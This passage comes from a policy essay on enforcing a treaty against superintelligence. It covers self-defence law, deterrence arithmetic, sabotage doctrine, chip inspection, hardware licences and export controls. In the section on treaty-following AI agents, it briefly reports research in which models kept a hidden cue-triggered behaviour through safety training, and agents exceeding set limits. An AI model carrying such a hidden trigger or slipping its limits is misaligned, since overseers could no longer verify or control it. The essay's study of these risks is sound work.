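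Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter allows it "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional test comes from an exchange of letters after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run would not meet this test, because it is not an attack and the state that runs it may intend no harm.

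One could object that the test assumes a danger becomes visible while there is still time to stop it. If nobody could control a superintelligence after its creation, the last chance to act would come while the project still looked like ordinary computing. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but governments have mostly rejected similar ones. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from later building nuclear weapons, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. States have not been entirely consistent, though, and few protested when Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

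Consent would be a better legal basis. A state may invite foreign troops onto its territory, and parties to the draft would arguably have agreed in advance to certain attacks. The Treaty of Guarantee of 1960 is a discouraging precedent. It gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and Turkish troops remain there. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force, and whether a state can consent in advance to an attack that it opposes at the time.

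Consent could not justify attacking a state that never joined, because a treaty imposes no duties on outsiders. Under the draft, a state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. But it could argue that its consent to being attacked ended with its membership.

"Credible evidence" is also a low standard for starting a war. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that turned out not to exist. The draft makes mistakes about intent more likely, because it presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. A company that exceeded the training limit while building a translation system would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence.

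The promise not to retaliate would be the least reliable part of Article XII, because the state expected to keep it would, according to its attacker, have already broken a more important promise. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 as precedents. None of those targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both can. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

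Article XII could deter a breach even if its legal basis is doubtful. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat so that each government knows what the other would regard as a reason to attack. Knowing this would help prevent a war that starts because one side misjudged the other, but only if both sides believe the threat.

### When a breach puts the violator beyond punishment

The draft includes force because punishment after the event may come too late. The compliance condition set out earlier assumes that other states can still punish the violator after the breach, but a state that controlled a superintelligence might be safe from punishment altogether. If q is the chance that the breach has this effect, the condition becomes

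g ≤ (1 − q)·p·L·(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

In the earlier example, the state gains 10 by breaching, and endless punishment adds up to 60.8. If the state has a 90% chance of escaping punishment, the expected punishment is only 6.08, so it does better by breaching.

| Chance that the breach puts the violator beyond punishment | Value of endless punishment | Periods of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.8 | 4 |
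| 50% | 30.4 | 8 |
| 80% | 12.16 | 34 |
| 90% | 6.08 | No length is enough |

Even a 12% chance of escape would make four periods too few. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true chance. The gain from superintelligence might also be far larger than 10, which would make deterrence even harder.

Stopping a project before it succeeds changes the result much more than lengthening the punishment does. Suppose other states can stop half of all projects this way and then punish the governments whose projects they stop. The expected gain falls from 10 to 5, and the chance of escape falls from 90% to 45%. Endless punishment is then worth 33.44, and four periods of punishment are again enough to deter the breach. The calculation leaves out the consequences of stopping a project, which could include war.

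Finke assumes that the parties have no means of stopping each other. In his scenario, great powers comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, and material penalties matter little. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but he is unsure whether they would. If they didn't, a violator would lose little by being distrusted. Guzman's account also implies that reputation deters least when the temptation to violate is greatest. Reputation might be enough to make a great power report AI incidents, which is a small burden, but it is unlikely to make one give up a technology that its leaders believe would decide who dominates the century.

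### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter each other without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Because every government expects this response, the threat should deter them all from trying.

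They believe great powers are already close to this position, because data centres are large and exposed and rivals can spy on the companies that run them. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities. Scher and colleagues chose not to require remote sites in their draft, partly because they think others could shut down most data centres without much harm to people nearby.

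Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the dangerous system exists, so it must identify which of its rival's many training runs is dangerous. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, questioned in 2025 whether a state could judge this correctly, or disable a project spread over many sites, without starting a wider war. David Abecassis, who helped write the treaty draft, argued the same year that deterrence would need clearer limits and better monitoring than MAIM provided.

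A treaty would supply some of what MAIM lacks, including a clear limit. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is arbitrary, but both sides would know when a run had crossed it. A treaty would also give states a stronger legal basis for measures short of force. If no agreement forbids a project, a rival that sabotages it can't call the sabotage a countermeasure, because the state running the project has broken no promise.

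A register of data centres also serves as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage of the draft, because consolidated sites are easier to watch and to disable. But Iran has refused to let inspectors into its bombed sites partly because their reports could guide the next attack. A government that expected Protective Actions would have a similar reason to keep some chips off the register.

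### Whether middle powers could do it

Other states might be able to put pressure on both great powers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would ban superintelligence at home and restrict trade with any country that pursued it, including the United States and China. The coalition would tighten the restrictions if the country persisted, and would treat a serious attempt to build superintelligence as a threat that could justify self-defence. As with the Montreal Protocol, the trade restrictions would hurt outsiders more as more countries joined.

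Middle powers supply equipment, materials and parts that AI developers need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make much of the memory that goes into AI systems, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment. If these countries acted together, they could delay most new production. They could not switch off chips already delivered, so the pressure would build slowly. It might also speed up China's efforts to make everything itself.

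The larger problem is that these countries may not be willing to take the risk. In 2025 the EU accepted American tariffs partly because it depended on the United States for its defence. Chatham House finds that middle powers have become less willing to support strict rules because they worry about losing access to advanced AI. The September call suggests that some of them have become bolder, but it contained no threats, and Japan and South Korea did not sign it. A coalition without those two countries would lack two of the suppliers it most needs.

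### States that fear superintelligence themselves

Scher and colleagues reject the assumption made so far that a state would gain from breaking the treaty. They call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory, because they think a superintelligence would destroy its builder along with everyone else.

A government that believes a breach could destroy its own country may comply even if nobody would punish it. Suppose it values success at 10 and its country's destruction at −1,000. If it puts the risk of destruction at 10%, the expected value of a breach is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so it complies without enforcement. If it puts the risk at 0.5%, the expected value is 4.95, so enforcement is needed to deter a breach. The expected value is zero at a risk of about 1%.

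The example compares a breach with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. A government that expects its rival to cheat faces a different choice, because its own restraint would not remove the danger. It may prefer to take the risk with its own engineers in charge. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for joining the race, that it would happen without him. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. So even two governments that fear superintelligence would need a way to check on each other, though they could rely much less on punishment.

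Neither the United States nor China seems worried enough to stop, and Scher and colleagues reached the same judgment in mid-2025. VOA reports that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, but a government can believe that and still race to build a system it expects to control.

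Beliefs can also change after a state has joined. If Chinese researchers persuaded their government that they had learned to make superintelligence safe, China would again see a benefit in building it, even if the United States still feared it. An American president who fears the technology may also be succeeded by one who doesn't. Scher and colleagues therefore do not rely on fear of superintelligence alone. They also want the threat of Protective Actions to deter governments that see it as a benefit.

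### Whether only law-abiding states would be bound

A common objection is that a treaty would restrain honest states while others cheated. American and Chinese records with international rulings do not support Dodge and Hochberg's version of this objection. A stronger version is that China could hide violations more easily. An American company that broke the rules would have to hide this from its employees, investors and the press, while a Chinese state project would face less scrutiny. Scher and colleagues propose asylum for people who report violations, but someone inside a closed military site in either country might never get the chance to seek it.

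The Vienna Convention would let a state that discovers serious cheating suspend its own obligations under the agreement. The honest state's loss therefore depends on how long the cheating goes unnoticed.

Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If the United States stopped while China secretly continued at its usual pace, China would catch up after seven months and lead by five months after a year. The United States would also need time to put its researchers and chips back to work. If China stopped and the United States cheated, China would be nineteen months behind after a year. On these assumptions, China has more to lose from trusting the United States than the United States has from trusting China, so Chinese officials could make the same objection with at least as much reason.

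The objection is strongest against promises that nobody can check. If the United States or China let an AI system choose and launch a strike, the other country would see the damage but could not tell whether an officer had approved it.

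## Restraints on AI built in before a breach

How easily a state could hide a breach of an AI agreement depends largely on what the parties do beforehand. They can count chips, put cameras in data centres or install hardware that shuts down unless it has permission to run. Such measures make a breach easier to see or slower to carry out, which matters most when punishment afterwards would come too late.

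### What inspectors could check

Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas, so most proposals for checking compliance begin with them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check on each other if either were willing to spend billions of dollars to cheat. Scher later led the work on the draft treaty.

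To locate the chips, each state would register its data centres. Inspectors would visit them, check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure no chips left. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of who owns them. Secret data centres are harder still. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find a site with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they would not rely on finding smaller ones.

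Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, because a chip that trains a forbidden system looks much like one that answers customers' questions. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long each method would take to prepare.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Declared chips are where they should be | Misses undeclared chips | Under a year |
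| Limiting connections between groups of chips | The groups are not training one large system together | New training methods need less communication | Under a year |
| Re-running parts of a declared job | The chips did the work that their owner reported | Needs access to secret code and a data centre both sides trust | 1–5 years |
| Secure devices attached to chips | What each chip is doing | The maker could hide a flaw in the device | 2–5 years |

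The second method limits communication between groups of chips, because training a system requires far more of it than using one. Chips that train a system together must keep exchanging corrections to it. For a system with 100 billion adjustable numbers, one round of corrections can come to about 200 gigabytes, while a written answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. They could verify this by checking the cables, without reading any code. However, engineers are learning to train systems with far less communication, and a state that wanted to cheat would use those techniques.

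*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of checks that could back each other up. Three use technology on or around the chips. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a breach and the layers were independent, the three that rely on people would together have a 78% chance of catching it, and all six would have a 95% chance. But a state that kept its project to a few loyal engineers might defeat all three human layers at once, which would make their combined chance much lower than 78%.

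The human layers need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. They did find a plausible answer to every problem they identified.

### Making a breach a hundred times slower

Scher and Thiergart suggest that checks should make a violation much harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that normally takes a few months would then take many years, leaving more time for the secret to leak and for rivals to act.

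Whether this is enough depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a training run would reach the limit in the following times.

| H100 chips working together | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
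|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years |

If inspectors accounted for all but 100 of a state's 10,000 chips, any prohibited run would take 100 times as long. That delay would come close to preventing a run of 10²⁶ operations, but a run of 10²⁴ would still take less than a year, and 100 chips fit in a small room. The draft deals with this by requiring inspection of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

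That limit is much stricter than anything Baker and colleagues claim to be able to check. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's limit. A treaty with a higher limit would be easier to verify, but it would permit more dangerous systems. As researchers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations, a treaty would also have to lower its limit, and each reduction would make checking harder.

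### Whether China's compliance could be verified

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, rejects the whole idea. In September 2026 he argued that the United States could not check whether China was keeping an AI agreement, though it had been able to check whether the Soviet Union kept its nuclear promises. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

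He is right that much of the technology is not ready. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite without Moscow's help, but it cannot use satellites to see what a chip is computing. If China allowed no inspectors and the United States had to rely on spying alone, it could not be confident that China was complying.

But verification also depends on how much access the other side allows. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for decades before accepting them in the 1987 INF treaty. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart find that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

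Sacks's claim is therefore too broad. With wide access, inspectors could probably verify a limit on large training runs at declared sites, and they could begin within about a year. They would be much less likely to find a few hundred hidden chips. Nobody has tested whether China would grant such access. American companies and intelligence agencies would also have to open their sites to Chinese inspectors, and they might object as strongly as China would.

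### Chips that need a rival's permission

Inspectors can report a breach but can't stop it, so some researchers propose AI chips with a built-in way to stop one. Finke describes a version in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any party can halt another's AI development by withholding the key it holds.

The most developed design comes from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes putting a small security processor next to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. The processor could check what the chip was doing or block it from running. In some versions, opening the case destroys the chip.

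One way to use this device is to make chips depend on a licence that expires. Suppose every chip in the United States and China needs a new digital licence each month, valid only if both governments have signed it. If the United States suspects China of a breach, it stops signing, and China's chips stop within a month. China can do the same to the United States. As with snapback, the penalty takes effect unless both sides agree to prevent it. Under the draft treaty's council, by contrast, nothing happens when the two disagree.

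Withholding a licence to run AI chips is closer to prison than to a fine, because it takes away a state's means to continue the breach. But it would also give each government power over the other's hospitals, banks and factories as they came to depend on AI. China might withhold its signature in a dispute over Taiwan. Adding keyholders would reduce that danger. If five states held keys and a licence needed any three signatures, no state acting alone could shut down another's chips, and an accused state with one ally could not keep its own running. But the United States and China would then have to trust three other states with their economies.

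Each side would also have to trust the device. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied there were any. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers having rivals develop a design together, or using redundant designs so that they don't have to rely on just one. The chips would still be in the territory of a state whose engineers could spend years trying to extract the keys.

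Nobody has used such a system between rival states. Scher and Thiergart thought developers would need one to two years for a simple version that reports a chip's location, plus about a year to make the devices and fit them to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for expiring licences and built-in limits on computation as part of a global "pause button", but they acknowledge that the hardware is not ready.

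### Deposits and other costly promises

A state could also make its promise more believable by arranging to lose something if it broke that promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise not to use AI this way differs from a promise not to build it, but both have to hold after the balance of power has changed.

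They distinguish costly signals from what they call foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal can be a public vow that a president would be embarrassed to break. A foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible, whatever the president wants. They also consider escrow, but place it among the more speculative options, which partly depend on technology that does not exist.

In an ordinary escrow, someone deposits money with a third party and loses it if they break their promise. States have done this before. Under the 1981 deal that ended the embassy hostage crisis, Iran put $1 billion into an account at a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won claims against it, and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid many claimants who might otherwise have got nothing. But Iran stopped topping it up in the 1990s, and the tribunal hearing the claims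 could only rule that Iran had broken its promise.

A deposit would have to be enormous to stop a state from building superintelligence. Suppose a government thinks success would be worth $20 trillion and would lose a $1 trillion deposit by trying. The deposit would deter the government only if it put its chance of success below 5%. The underlying difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a sum that is vast today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. They also point out that governments change, so a rival that trusts one president has little reason to trust the next.

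They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. If China doubts that the United States will ever have such power, or expects to catch up within a few years, a modest commitment could be enough to keep it from attacking first. That argument is sensible for reducing the risk of war, but it doesn't apply well to a treaty against building superintelligence, because a government that wants to cheat has an incentive to make the same modest commitments as an honest one.

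### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

As governments hand more work to AI agents, they may come to rely on them to breach treaties. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. For example, a military agent might refuse to attack a power grid that the treaty protects, much as a soldier may refuse an unlawful order. The treaty would be part of the agent's design, so nobody would have to sue or retaliate to make it comply.

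If such an agent broke the treaty anyway, a government might blame the machine. The article would rule out that excuse by treating the agent's acts as acts of the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

It also assumes that developers can make agents follow a legal text reliably. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that even a leading company cannot always keep its agents within set limits.

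A rival would have even more trouble checking the design. It would want to test the agent, confirm that the tested version was the one in use, and check that the other government had no second, unrestricted agent. Even then, tests can miss a hidden instruction. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained AI models to behave well until a certain cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A government could plant similar behaviour in an agent that still passed every inspection.

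Neither government would willingly let the other examine its military AI that closely. A neutral body could run the tests inside secure hardware that revealed only the results, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. Inspectors would also need to know what all the large data centres were running to rule out a second agent. Treaty-following agents therefore depend on the verification described above and can't replace it. They might still prevent breaches that no leader had ordered, such as an agent finding its own way around a rule.

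### The record of chip export controls

Restraints on chips are more practical than restraints on most technologies because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and ASML depends on American and German parts. A refusal at any of these stages can stop production. The United States also claims the right to control foreign-made chips if their makers use American tools or software, so it can restrict sales by companies abroad.

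It has used this power against China since October 2022, without any treaty. But it has changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | American policy on AI chips for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans the most advanced chips and many tools for making them |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within it |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a still weaker chip, which halts sales |
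| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20, and later asks for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow the H200, which is over six times as powerful as the H20, for 25% of the revenue |

As of September 2026, Associated Press reported that American-led restrictions still kept the world's most advanced AI chips from China.

The controls have clearly reduced China's supply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Chinese researchers have had far less computing power because of them, but have been "incredibly inventive". DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first ban. We can't tell how much further China would have got without the controls, but they did not stop it from building strong models.

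Smuggling has weakened the controls further. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Running together, 140,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit in about five hours. American prosecutors have broken up some smuggling networks, including one they accused in December 2025 of handling $160 million worth of chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, often legally.

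China has tried to make its own AI chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older ones that produce fewer usable chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than China needed. But when the United States reopened sales of the H20 chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They seem to have accepted a shortage in return for depending less on a supplier that could cut them off again.

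This is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a treaty by denying chips. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, the threat works only while outsiders need what members sell, and using it early gives them a reason to stop depending on members. The sanctions on Iran showed that a penalty also has to end when the target complies. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip controls out of the incident-alert proposal it put to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026. China therefore had no prospect of getting more chips by agreeing to it.

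Verification might allow a better bargain. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how exported chips were used, it could replace blanket bans with conditional sales. China would get chips but could lose them if it cheated, and American companies would regain their Chinese customers.

### When companies would enforce a limit

Chipmakers and AI companies know more than any government about who buys chips and what the buyers do with them, but a limit on AI would cost many of these companies sales. Nvidia responded to each round of export controls with a slightly weaker chip for China, which was legal but defeated part of the controls' purpose. The Associated Press reports that Nvidia has generally favoured some exports to China, arguing that they keep Chinese developers using American technology.

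A company may still support a limit that binds its competitors too, or one that opens a market it would otherwise lose. DuPont had both reasons to back limits on CFCs, because it expected to sell the substitutes. Nvidia could have a similar reason to support checks on chips if it could not sell to China without them, but it would have no such reason to support a cap on how many chips the world may use.

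Some companies have given up sales without being ordered to. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would no longer serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, and an executive estimated the lost revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision also kept Anthropic's technology from Chinese competitors, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a limit that mainly constrained itself.

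The voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 says only that each company "should" adopt several layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government points out that this wording does not compel anyone to do anything, and that the accord leaves the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead unchanged. A company that honoured it while its rivals did not would lose ground to them.

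Most companies will probably enforce a costly limit only when a government makes them. Large penalties can then make them so careful that they avoid even lawful business, as banks did with Iran. But the restraint lasts only as long as the order, and Nvidia was ready to sell the H20 chip again as soon as the US government allowed it. Companies are also unlikely to enforce a treaty against their own government. If the United States broke an AI agreement, Nvidia would not cut off American laboratories on China's behalf.

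China would therefore see a treaty that relied on American chipmakers as one that the United States could enforce but China could not. Suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could reduce that imbalance if their governments ordered them to treat both powers alike. So far, those governments have mostly followed American policy on chips.

### The time that these measures buy

A great power that decides to break an agreement can order inspectors to leave, take over the data centres they were watching and announce its withdrawal. None of the measures above can stop a government from doing this on its own territory.

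A state could still expel inspectors, but it would have to do so openly. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, so other states would not have to prove what was happening inside the facilities. They could respond on the day the inspectors left by cutting off new chips, resuming their own AI work or, under the draft treaty, taking Protective Actions.

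How long they would have depends on the hardware. At a declared site with 10,000 ordinary H100s, the government could exceed the draft's limit three days after the inspectors left. Building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer, though nobody knows how long. If the chips needed monthly licences and destroyed themselves when opened, the government would have to defeat the locks or replace the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that replacing a large share of the world's AI chips would take over a year, and a state cut off by foreign suppliers might need much longer. A secret stock of unlocked chips would shorten that time, so inspectors would need to trace old chips as well as new ones.

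In the same way, the 2015 Iran deal gave other states more time to respond to a breach, but the IAEA's board later took fifteen months to refer one to the Security Council. If the parties to an AI agreement moved that slowly, even a year's warning would run out before they agreed on a response.
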